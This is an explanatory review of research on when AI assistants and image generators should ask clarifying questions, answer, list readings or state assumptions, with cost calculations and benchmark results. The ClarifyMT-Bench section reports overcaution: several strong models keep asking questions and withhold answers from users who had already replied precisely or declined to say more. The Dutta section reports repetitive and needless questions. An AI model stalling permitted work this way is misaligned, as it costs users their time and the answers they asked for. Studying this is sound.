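By default, language models neither list the readings of an ambiguous question nor ask which one is meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA*, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they just replied to it, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

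When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models correctly identified roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer, most gave an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and none responded with a clarifying question to more than 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous (%) | Clear questions it called ambiguous (%) | Ambiguous questions it asked about (%) | The same, with retrieved text (%) |
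|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models contain more information about ambiguity than their responses show. They suspect that training rewards confident answers, but they didn't test this.

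The models may be worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title implies, however. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its judgements hardly helped to tell the two apart. GPT-4o did somewhat better, but if it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 462 ambiguous questions and 263 clear ones, so more than a third of its requests would have been needless. It even called about 65 per cent of the workers' rewritten questions ambiguous, although these were meant to have only one reading. The instructions may partly explain these results, because they defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any short question.

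Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the two kinds of question apart better than the other nine models, yet it asked about only 2.3 per cent of the ambiguous ones. So there is a gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it, even if it is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Part of the gap may come from the test, which told the models to answer.

Giving the models passages from Wikipedia made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification less often. With the passages, GPT-4o recognised only 62.4 per cent of the ambiguous questions, though it correctly identified more of the clear ones. Su and Cardie think the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. A page about one Clay Matthews could have this effect, because it gives a figure for sacks and may never mention the other player of that name.

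All ten models were old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. Dutta and colleagues found the same habit in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out that year. When given no hint that a question might be ambiguous, both usually answered straight away. They seldom asked anything, so they almost never asked irrelevant or repetitive questions. On *AmbigQA* questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. Real users would probably meet fewer errors, since the study counted rare readings as heavily as common ones. Newer models have since replaced these two as well.

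### When a question is worth its cost

Whether a model should ask more often depends on what a question costs and what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess at the reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. A guess costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × L. A question costs c whatever the user meant. The system should therefore ask when:

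(1 − p) × L > c

In the earlier example, a user asked for a picture of "the Bean" and mentioned a seed catalogue, and the probability that they wanted the vegetable was 0.86. Suppose it takes the user 18 seconds to read and answer a clarifying question.

- If the picture is a quick sketch that takes one minute to redo, guessing costs 0.14 × 1 = 0.14 minutes on average. This is less than 0.3, so the system should draw the vegetable.
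- If the picture is going straight to a printer and a wasted print run costs 200 minutes, guessing costs 0.14 × 200 = 28 minutes on average. The system should ask.

With these figures, asking becomes worthwhile once a mistake wastes a little over two minutes. For the print run, the system would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure for guessing to make sense. But asking can take more time than it saves, even when the system is wrong fairly often. If 100 users request the sketch, asking all of them takes 30 minutes of their time, while redrawing the 14 wrong sketches takes 14 minutes.

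The rule assumes that the user's reply settles the matter. In practice, people misread questions or answer in a hurry. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about AI agents that remember their users' preferences, includes a proof for replies that may be wrong. If ε is the probability of a wrong reply, and the system always acts on the reply it gets, the condition becomes:

(1 − p) × L > c + ε × L

With ε at 5 per cent, asking is still worthwhile for the print run, since 28 is more than 0.3 + 10. But the expected loss after asking is now about 10 minutes instead of zero, so it would be wise to show the user a proof before printing. If the replies were wrong more than 14 per cent of the time, the system would do better to act on its own guess. The derivation assumes that users are equally likely to err in either direction.

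The rule also assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that guesses the system rates at 0.86 are right 86 per cent of the time. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, guessing at the sketch wastes an average of 0.4 minutes and the system should have asked. Language models are probably overconfident most often with famous names. A model that considers only the best-known Clay Matthews will set p close to 1 and answer without asking, even when the user means the other one.

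The burden of a question also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and cites studies in which the harm from an interruption depended on when it came. Eighteen seconds is a fair estimate for someone already looking at the chat window, but if a user has left an agent to work overnight, a question at midnight could delay the work by eight hours.

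Some recent systems generalize the rule to allow questions that only narrow down the possibilities. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model scores each possible question by estimating how much the answers would improve its decision and subtracting a fixed penalty per question. It then asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to ambiguous questions like those in *AmbigQA*.

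### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to weigh similar drawbacks without calculating them. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose replies in situations such as a customer at a bar asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Participants knew either that customers almost certainly preferred one category or that they were equally likely to want either.

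When they didn't know what the customer preferred, people tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. When they could guess the customer's preference and the menu was long, they often named only the drinks the customer would probably want. The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. For a guess, this is the (1 − p) × L in the rule above. Listing everything avoids that risk but has its own disadvantage, d, which grows with the length of the list. A system that can guess, ask or list should compare (1 − p) × L, c and d, and choose the option with the smallest value.

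A second experiment, with about 120 people, used instructions instead of questions. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Across the scenarios, people rated their likelihood of asking about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there were two options instead of one, but a third option made no further difference. Raising the stakes, for example from opening a cabinet to breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, increased the rating by only about four points, much less than the rule would predict. But these were imagined situations, and asking a friend about a cabinet is so easy that people might do it even when little depends on the answer.

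When people work together, they often act first and check afterwards. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 conversations from the video game Minecraft in which one player told another, the builder, where to place coloured blocks. In 16 places, a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the game. The builders never asked which one was meant, but placed the blocks and then said something like "like this?"

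The language models asked more often at these points. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases, and three other models asked about two or three. However, the models' instructions required them to ask if anything was potentially unclear, and the human builders had no such instruction. So the result doesn't show that models are naturally more inclined to ask than people. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models asked less often than people did.

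The human builders did ask questions, but mostly about the task. When the architect wanted two blocks added to make a T shape, the builder asked what colour they should be. Guessing what a phrase like "the red end" means makes sense if moving a block takes a second and the architect is watching, since a wrong guess is then quick to fix. But one builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and had to rebuild a large part of the structure, whereas a model given the same instruction generated a question about whether to mirror the blocks.

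A chatbot can copy this habit only if the user can notice the mistake. The architect knows what the finished structure should look like, but someone who asks for a player's career total usually doesn't know the number.

### Teaching models to ask

A model that learns to ask clarifying questions must also learn when to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations that each begin with an unclear request and a clarifying question. A simulated user then replies in one of six ways. If the reply is precise, or if the user refuses to say more, the model should answer. If the reply is vague, off the point, contradictory or factually wrong, it should generally ask again.

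Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations get longer. This is true of some models, such as the small Qwen2.5-7B, which asked again after only 36.5 per cent of the vague replies. But several stronger models had the opposite problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 95.5 per cent of the vague replies, but it answered only 48.7 per cent of the users who had replied precisely and 14.5 per cent of those who had refused to say more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36.8 and 35.6 per cent of these two groups respectively.

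The average scores don't show this difference. Four of the six kinds of reply call for another question, so a system that always asked would score about 67 per cent. The ten models scored between 57.9 and 77.1 per cent, and few did much better than that.

The researchers' remedy, ClarifyAgent, uses separate prompts to work out what information is missing, what kind of user is replying, and whether to ask or answer, without retraining the model. It raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.2 to 88.4 per cent, and its score with users who refused to say more from 44.4 to 81.7 per cent. Some of the gain was to be expected, because ClarifyAgent sorts users into the same six types that the researchers used to create the conversations, and real people may not fit those types as well.

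Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a model to decide whether to answer or ask. They built a game from shopping dialogues in which a customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?" and the system must work out which item the customer means. It can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price and position. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, so by the rule above the system should ask whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure. If two jackets are equally likely, a guess scores on average 1 point less than a right answer, while a question loses only 0.1.

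Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases with only one possible item, and asked none in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers to put an item in the basket or help with something else, rather than attempts to clarify. It identified the right item 78.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a version that never asked questions (79.2 per cent).

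In the researchers' method, BACE, one model writes both a possible question and a possible answer, and a small trained component chooses between them, using a running list of the items that the customer's replies haven't ruled out. BACE scored an average of 0.940 out of 1 per case. More than 99 per cent of its decisions followed a simple policy of asking as long as more than one item remained on the list.

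A model trained to copy ideal sequences of questions did almost as well, earning 0.938 points. BACE was clearly better only on the hardest cases, where it asked the right number of questions and found the right item 56.2 per cent of the time, against 47.9 per cent for the imitating model. BACE's advantage is that it can learn from the final score, while imitation requires someone to supply the ideal move at every step.

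The game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is noticing that a request is ambiguous. The system receives a list of possible items, and for a clear request that list contains only one, so it can tell whether to ask by counting. A chatbot asked about Clay Matthews has to work out that two people have that name. The simulated customer also always answers correctly. The results are good evidence that a model can learn when to stop asking, but they provide little evidence about whether it can learn to notice ambiguity.

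### Answering for every reading

A short list of answers avoids both the extra exchange and the risk of a wrong guess. "Clay Matthews Jr. had 69.5 sacks and his son, Clay Matthews III, had 91.5" takes a few seconds to read, less than the 18 seconds a clarifying question takes. The *AmbigQA* questions have 2.1 distinct answers on average, so most lists would be short.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write such lists, with each reading next to its answer. One example uses a passage about the history of Silesia, a region of central Europe. The user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia, then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The model's list has three possible readings: the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (early Poland) and the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire).

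The training method needs only questions paired with all their valid answers. The model gets a higher reward for including more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, and a lower one for adding invalid answers to a clear question. After training, the model included every valid answer for 61.0 per cent of the ambiguous questions about passages, up from 45.5 per cent. A version of Qwen3 about 60 times as large, given only instructions, did so for 50.4 per cent.

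On clear questions, the model included the right answer 90.9 per cent of the time, but it often added others. Only 40.7 per cent of the answers it gave to these questions were right, about the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra readings is better than silently committing to the wrong one. For ordinary questions, extra readings are a nuisance and may make the user doubt a clear answer. The problem was much smaller when the model turned requests into database queries: 74.7 per cent of its answers to clear requests were right. The researchers could check those answers exactly during training by running the queries.

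Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, a system trained to ask clarifying questions. On a measure of similarity to the correct answers, listing scored 83.0 and asking scored 75.1. This is the most direct comparison of the two policies, but ACT used an older model, Zephyr 7B, so some of the difference may come from the models instead of the policies.

Lists also get worse as they get longer. Saparina and Lapata allowed at most five readings and suggest asking a question instead when there are more. Participants in the bar experiment also asked when the menu was long. A name like David Miller, which dozens of people share, is an obvious case for asking. Listing is also a poor choice when each answer takes a lot of time or computation to produce, which is one reason to have image generators ask before they draw.

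### Guessing and stating the assumption

A system can also answer for one reading and say which one it chose: "Clay Matthews III had 91.5 sacks. If you meant his father, let me know." This takes the user barely longer to read than a plain answer, and it makes a wrong guess less harmful. Suppose a journalist would need 20 minutes to correct a wrong total after publishing it, but only one minute to ask again after noticing the mistake at once. With p at 0.86, a silent guess loses 2.8 minutes on average, while a clarifying question takes 0.3 minutes, so the system should ask rather than guess silently. If the journalist always reads the stated assumption, a guess that includes it loses only 0.14 minutes on average plus a few seconds of reading, which is less than the time a question takes.

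The evidence for this policy is mostly indirect. In Dutta and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's conversations averaged 1.90 turns when it answered first and the simulated user corrected it. So guessing and then fixing the error is quick, at least when the user always notices the error. Real users often won't notice if the answer doesn't say who it is about.

Saparina and Lapata argue that a wrong answer is easier to reject if the reading behind it is stated next to it. They asked three people to judge 172 pairs of readings and answers, who found that the stated reading fitted the answer about 90 per cent of the time. So a model can usually describe what it has assumed. The calculation for the journalist depends on how often users read such a statement or act on it, which none of these studies measured.

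Stating the assumption works best when one reading is much more likely than the others and a mistake is easy to undo. It doesn't help if the system acts on the assumption before the user can correct it, for example by emailing the wrong David Miller.

### When the model knows only one reading

These policies all require the system to know that there is another reading. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that ambiguity therefore depends on the model as well as on the question. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Only a model that knows about both films has a choice to make.

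They call the full set of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the answers that a particular model can reliably give "model ambiguity". The model should then act according to how many valid answers it knows:

- none: say that it can't answer
- one: answer
- two or more: ask which reading the user means

Tang and colleagues count a model's answers by asking it several times to list every plausible one. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?", and then answers that question afresh. An answer stays on the list if the model keeps returning to it. This removed many invented answers, particularly from smaller models. With the more capable GPT-5.5, asking once for all plausible answers worked almost as well. On 100 carefully checked questions, asking once scored 68.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines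 completeness and accuracy, and the full method scored 68.9. An older technique scored higher than both, at 77.9.

The argument helps explain some of the failures to ask. A model can't be expected to ask about a film it has never heard of, and more capable models will have more reason to ask because they know more of the valid answers. Checking the questions also revealed missing and mistaken answers in *AmbigQA*, so some of the "clear" questions that models called ambiguous may have been ambiguous.

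But the question remains ambiguous for the user. The answer "Scarlett Johansson" doesn't help somebody who grew up with the 1967 film, even if the model could identify no other film. Under the proposed rule, the less information a model has, the more readily it commits to its only answer. Naming the film in the answer would be safer, even when the model can identify only one, because the user could then see if it was the wrong film. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A model might recognise that there was an earlier film without having information about its cast, and it could say so or look the cast up.

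### The case against frequent questions

Asking more questions does not always make a model's answers more accurate. Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. On the *AmbigQA* questions, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but conversations grew from 1.90 to 4.20 turns. An average conversation included 1.83 questions about something the model had already asked or the user had already explained. The model also asked many more irrelevant questions. Its final answers were no more accurate, at 59.8 per cent compared with 63.5 per cent before.

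In the conversations, after the user had explained which sense of "why" they meant, the model sometimes divided that sense into finer ones and asked about those. It also asked users to confirm readings it had already worked out correctly. The simulated user continued for up to ten turns, but most people asking about a sports statistic would give up sooner.

Questions did less harm when the task limited what the model could ask about. Drawing a chart from a table of data leaves fewer details to clarify, such as the axes, than an open-ended conversation does. For chart requests, the same instruction lengthened conversations only from 1.83 to 2.30 turns, and the share of conversations without any wrong assumption, repetition or irrelevant question rose from 19.9 to 29.6 per cent.

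More careful instructions gave better results. Dutta and colleagues used an AI coding tool to review 600 conversations for recurring mistakes, then wrote a prompt that tells the model when to ask and how specific to be. On *AmbigQA*, the prompt raised the share of conversations without any of the three faults from 31.8 to 39.5 per cent and added only 0.2 turns. The model still made 0.68 wrong assumptions per conversation, so it was guessing most of the time. Guessing is probably right for questions about films and sports, since a wrong guess is usually easy to correct.

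The strongest argument against asking often is that everybody has to answer the questions, including the majority whose meaning was obvious. People who get a needless question every few minutes may also start answering without reading, which makes their replies less reliable. But a wrong guess can also harm people outside the conversation, as it did when Google's summary accused the wrong musician, and L should include that harm. This is why a single threshold for all requests would work badly, and why the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models leave room for judgement.

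A system can spare users repeated questions by remembering their replies. Once a user has said that they mean the older Clay Matthews, asking again later in the conversation takes their time and adds no information. If the user declines to clarify, as some of the simulated users did in the tests by Luo and colleagues, the system should give its best answer and say which reading it has assumed.

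## Image generators that ask before they draw

A text-to-image model normally draws something for any prompt, however vague, and the user has to reword the prompt if the picture is wrong. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three prototype agents from Google DeepMind that ask the user questions first. The agents also display their assumptions about the picture so that the user can correct them.

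Each agent combines a language model, Gemini 1.5, with an image generator, Imagen 3, and works in a loop:

1. Gemini reads the prompt and lists the things the picture might contain, with their possible qualities and positions.
2. It arranges these in a "belief graph", which records how likely and how important each one is.
3. The agent asks a question.
4. The user answers it or edits the graph directly.
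5. Gemini adds the new information to the prompt and builds a new graph from it, and the agent can then ask another question.
6. Imagen draws the picture from the updated prompt.

### The belief graph

One of the paper's examples is a prompt for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table. The graph includes the breakfast and the table, and also things the prompt doesn't mention, such as a fork, which has a 35 per cent probability of appearing. It gives American cuisine a probability of 9 per cent and lists alternatives. A user who wants an Indian breakfast can select that cuisine from a menu without rewriting the prompt.

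All three agents build the graph the same way, but they choose their questions differently. The scoring agent uses a formula. The graph-reading agent gives Gemini the graph and the conversation so far and has it write a question. The conversation-only agent gives Gemini the conversation and some general advice about good questions, but not the graph.

The scoring agent's formula for a quality, such as an animal's colour, is:

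score = importance of the object × importance of the quality × P(object appears) × H

H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy of the possible values, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one value is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more values. In another of the paper's examples, a dog chases a rabbit. The rabbit's expression is scared with probability 0.8, determined (0.1) or playful (0.1), so H is about 0.92. Multiplying by its importance of 0.5 gives 0.46. The style of the dog's coat has five possible values, none with a probability above 0.3, so H is about 2.17. Multiplying by its importance of 0.6 gives 1.30. If the two animals are equally important and certain to appear, the agent will ask about the coat before the expression.

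### Results with a simulated user

To test the agents, Hahn and colleagues had a language model play the user. The model had a detailed description of a target image, while the agent got only a short prompt and could ask 15 questions. The targets came from three data sets: COCO-Captions, which contains everyday photos; ImageInWords, which contains photos and cartoons with long descriptions; and DesignBench, which contains 30 scenes that the researchers collected with artists and designers in mind.

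The table shows how well the final pictures matched the full descriptions, according to an automatic measure called VQAScore, where 1 is the best score.

| Data set | Single attempt, no questions | Scoring agent | Graph-reading agent | Conversation-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

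The questions clearly helped, although on ImageInWords the best agent scored 1.8 times as high as a single attempt, below the paper's claim of at least double. The agent that chose its questions without the graph scored highest on all three sets. The graph-reading agent relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes poor. So the graph may be more useful for showing the user what the agent has assumed than for choosing questions.

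Human raters also ranked the four pictures for each target. Hahn and colleagues report that the raters put an agent's picture first in more than 80 per cent of cases. Three of the four pictures came from agents, so random ranking would do so 75 per cent of the time. For content, the shares were not far above chance, at 82 per cent on COCO-Captions, 79 on ImageInWords and 87 on DesignBench. For style, they were 90, 84 and 97 per cent. The questions therefore seem to have improved style more than content, which is where a misread name causes errors.

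The simulated user did not tire of answering questions, but a real user would need four and a half minutes to answer 15 of them, assuming the 18 seconds per clarifying question used earlier. The match with the description stopped improving after about ten questions.

The researchers also surveyed 143 people who use image generators at least once a month. More than half said that needing many attempts frustrated them frequently or very frequently. About 91 per cent thought clarifying questions could help, although a third of these chose the weakest positive answer, "could help". The participants saw only mock-ups of the features, so the survey shows interest in the idea, not satisfaction with the agents.

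### Learning which questions to ask

DeepMind's agents follow instructions that the researchers wrote. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to ask the questions that most affect the result. Their example is a picture of a family having breakfast. If it is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is more useful than one about the food.

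The researchers start with a detailed description of a photo. One language model splits it into separate details, and another hides between one and 15 of them and writes a natural request from the rest. The agent, a version of Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the agent asks. The agent then writes its own description for the image generator, and a judge model checks it for the hidden details:

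score = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The agent attempts each training task 32 times, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that task. Details that are easy to guess appear in most attempts, so they make little difference to which ones score above average. The agent mainly gets credit for finding out things it couldn't have guessed.

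When allowed one question per hidden detail on 78 new photos, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details and the trained one 78.2 per cent. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained one 13.6 per cent, so training had improved the model's questions without improving its guesses.

When the trained agents could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The researchers trained another agent with simulated users who lost patience at unpredictable moments, but this didn't help. With impatient users, that agent recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, compared with 69.1 per cent for the agent trained with patient users.

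The researchers then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photo, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered questions until they wanted to stop. With the trained model, people answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers, so they read and wrote more in total.

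The pictures also improved more with the trained model, though the gains were small. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the photo rose from the participant's first prompt by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one. The first prompts were detailed, with a median of 74 words, which probably left less for the questions to add. Someone who types only "the Bean" might benefit more.

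### Rewriting the prompt without asking

The usual alternative to asking is to have a language model expand the prompt, as DALL-E 3 does. *Lens* (2026), a paper about Microsoft's image generator of the same name, calls this standard practice. Lens was trained on captions that average 109 words, so a long prompt resembles its training data more than a short one does. The language model that expands its prompts, GPT-5.5 by default, might turn "A surfer" into a surfer on a large wave under bright tropical sunlight.

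Microsoft's instructions tell the rewriter to keep the scene the user described and not to add important new objects. They also forbid questions, multiple options and words such as "maybe" and "or". These limits make sense because an image generator given "a sculpture or a vegetable" might draw both. But they also prevent the rewriter from flagging an ambiguous prompt. When the prompt mentions "the Bean", the rewriter has to pick one meaning, and the rule about keeping the user's scene doesn't help if it's unclear which scene the user meant.

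As with "bat", the added details then lock in that reading, for instance by placing the sculpture among Chicago skyscrapers. A user who sees only the finished picture may not know what went wrong. If they add "in a kitchen" to the prompt, they may get the sculpture in a kitchen.

Hidden rewriting can also interfere when users try to improve their own prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts. Those using DALL-E 3 got closer than those using DALL-E 2, and about half of the improvement came from writing prompts that suited the newer model. When GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, 58 per cent of the improvement disappeared. The participants had a fixed target, so many details that GPT-4 invented would have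 been wrong, though a user with only a vague idea might welcome them.

A rewriter can at least record its choices. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that lists the ambiguous parts of a prompt, with a reason and a question for each. Either the user or a language model then answers the questions. *SIDiffAgent* (2026) uses a similar list, in which the model can fill in a reading itself. In one example, a woman "painted her reflection", and the model takes this to involve a mirror image. If the system showed users this list, they could correct a wrong choice.

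### One request handled in four ways

Suppose a user asks for "a picture of the Bean for my kitchen". The capital letter suggests the sculpture, but people often hang pictures of food in kitchens. Assume the probability is 0.6 for the sculpture and 0.4 for the vegetable.

With silent rewriting, the system draws the sculpture. This takes no extra time for users who wanted the sculpture, but the others spend about a minute explaining the mistake and getting a new picture.

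When a prompt mentions "the Bean", the system asks, "Do you mean the sculpture in Chicago, a vegetable or something else?" Every user spends about 18 seconds on the question. The last option matters because "the Bean" could also be the user's cat.

The system assumes the user means the sculpture, draws it, and shows the label "The Bean: sculpture in Chicago" beside the picture, with a menu for switching to the vegetable. Reading the label takes perhaps three seconds, and changing it and getting a new picture takes another ten. Hahn and colleagues propose a similar interface, which shows the first pictures together with the questions and the graph.

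The system can draw a quick draft of each reading and let the user pick one. The fast version of Lens makes a picture in 0.84 seconds on a single high-end chip, so two drafts take less than two seconds. The total might be eight seconds once the user has looked at both and chosen.

| Method | Time if the user wants the sculpture (seconds) | Time if the user wants the vegetable (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
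|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rewriting | 0 | 60 | 24 |
| A question | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| An editable assumption | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Two drafts | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All these figures except the drawing time are rough guesses. By the rule in the previous section, asking the question is better than guessing silently, but stating an editable assumption or showing drafts is better than either. If the sculpture had a probability of 0.95, the user would lose an average of three seconds with silent rewriting and three and a half with the editable assumption, so there would be little reason to do more than draw the sculpture.

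Drafts are easy to judge because the user only has to recognise the right picture. However, the system has to write a separate prompt for each one, such as "*Cloud Gate* in Chicago" and "a kidney bean", because two drafts from the original prompt might both show the sculpture, or might each mix the two meanings. *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on making generated pictures more varied, notes that several pictures from one prompt can look very similar. Drafts also work badly if the generator is slow, or if the Bean is the cat, which the system can't draw without a photo or a description.

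The user's answers can also help after the pictures are drawn. Hahn and colleagues turned the first five answers from each conversation into yes-or-no checks and used them to choose the best of ten pictures. Average similarity to the target rose slightly, from 0.764 to 0.784. For the kitchen picture, checking that the bean is a vegetable could rule out a picture where the bean has a mirrored steel surface.

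### Double meanings and undecided users

Except for silent rewriting, these methods work only if the system notices the second meaning. Neither study of systems that ask questions tests whether they do. Hahn and colleagues aim to fill in missing details and explicitly set aside prompts with several meanings. Pranav M R and colleagues hide details but don't deliberately create ambiguous requests.

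A missing detail is a simpler problem than an ambiguous name. If the user asks for a breakfast without naming a cuisine, any breakfast fits the request. But if an agent assumes that "the Bean" means the sculpture, it could ask about the weather, the crowd and the skyline without discovering that the user wants a picture of a vegetable.

The belief graph might not reveal the problem. Objects mentioned in the prompt normally get a probability close to 1, so "the Bean" would look certain. To show the ambiguity, Gemini would have to list the sculpture and the vegetable as alternative values for the same object. The dog example suggests that it may not. The possible styles for the dog's coat include "shaggy" and "wavy", which suit fur, but elsewhere the graph describes the dog as wearing the coat. It seems to mix the two meanings of "coat" without marking them as alternatives, and a question about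 the coat's style wouldn't settle which one the user meant.

An earlier study, *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts, such as "An elephant and a bird flying". A small language model either asked a clarifying question or listed possible scenes for the user to choose from. It was better at writing questions than at listing scenes. Adding the user's reply to the prompt made the pictures more faithful overall but worse for some types of sentence. The researchers argue that common sense can't replace the user's answer, because somebody may want a flying elephant.

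But the main ambiguities in that study come from grammar or from unspecified details about people. The paper mentions "a picture of cricket", which could mean the insect or the game, but leaves such words to future work. It also focuses on resolving ambiguities rather than detecting them. A test for names could give an agent the prompt "a picture of the Bean" twice, with one simulated user who wants the sculpture and another who wants the vegetable. It should also include clear prompts, to show whether the agent asks needless questions.

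Simulated users also have a fixed goal, as did the people copying a photo. Real users may not have decided what they want, and seeing alternatives can change their minds. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 29 people made collages with four different interfaces. One interface offered several interpretations of the subject, based on controversies described in Wikipedia, before it drew anything. Participants said that 21 per cent of the pictures they added with this interface expanded their original idea, compared with 3 per cent when the generator simply drew the prompt.

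That interface offered different views of one subject and was designed to exclude other things with the same name, such as the footballer Gabriel Jesus when someone asked for Jesus. Still, the result suggests that drafts could also help people discover that they prefer another meaning. Somebody who asked for the Bean, meaning the sculpture, might see a draft of the vegetable and decide that picture would look better in the kitchen. A test that scores pictures only by their similarity to a fixed target would count the vegetable picture as a failure.

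## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, including what to do when a request is unclear. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Other developers have begun to write such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

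### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI built the new version of its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It calls the first of these the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

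In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The earlier wording is therefore still a reasonable guide except where he reports a change.

That earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intent behind it, using the context and the user's history if available. If the intent is still unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". A robust answer is presumably one that works for several readings, such as giving the career totals of both players called Clay Matthews.

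OpenAI also told the model to assume that users want what an "average, reasonable human being" would want, and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. For an ambiguous name, this amounts to assuming the most popular meaning. Any explicit or implicit instruction to the contrary overrides this default.

The 2025 text is stricter when the user may have made a mistake, and gives the example of a user who forgets a "not". The model should then lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything that could have serious consequences. A mistaken picture of the White House would hardly qualify, but an email to the wrong David Miller might.

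Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version discusses letter and spirit at greater length. The model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and should check with users who might regret a request on reflection. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A system would make this mistake if it drew the Leaning Tower of Pisa leaning because it assumed nobody could really want it straight.

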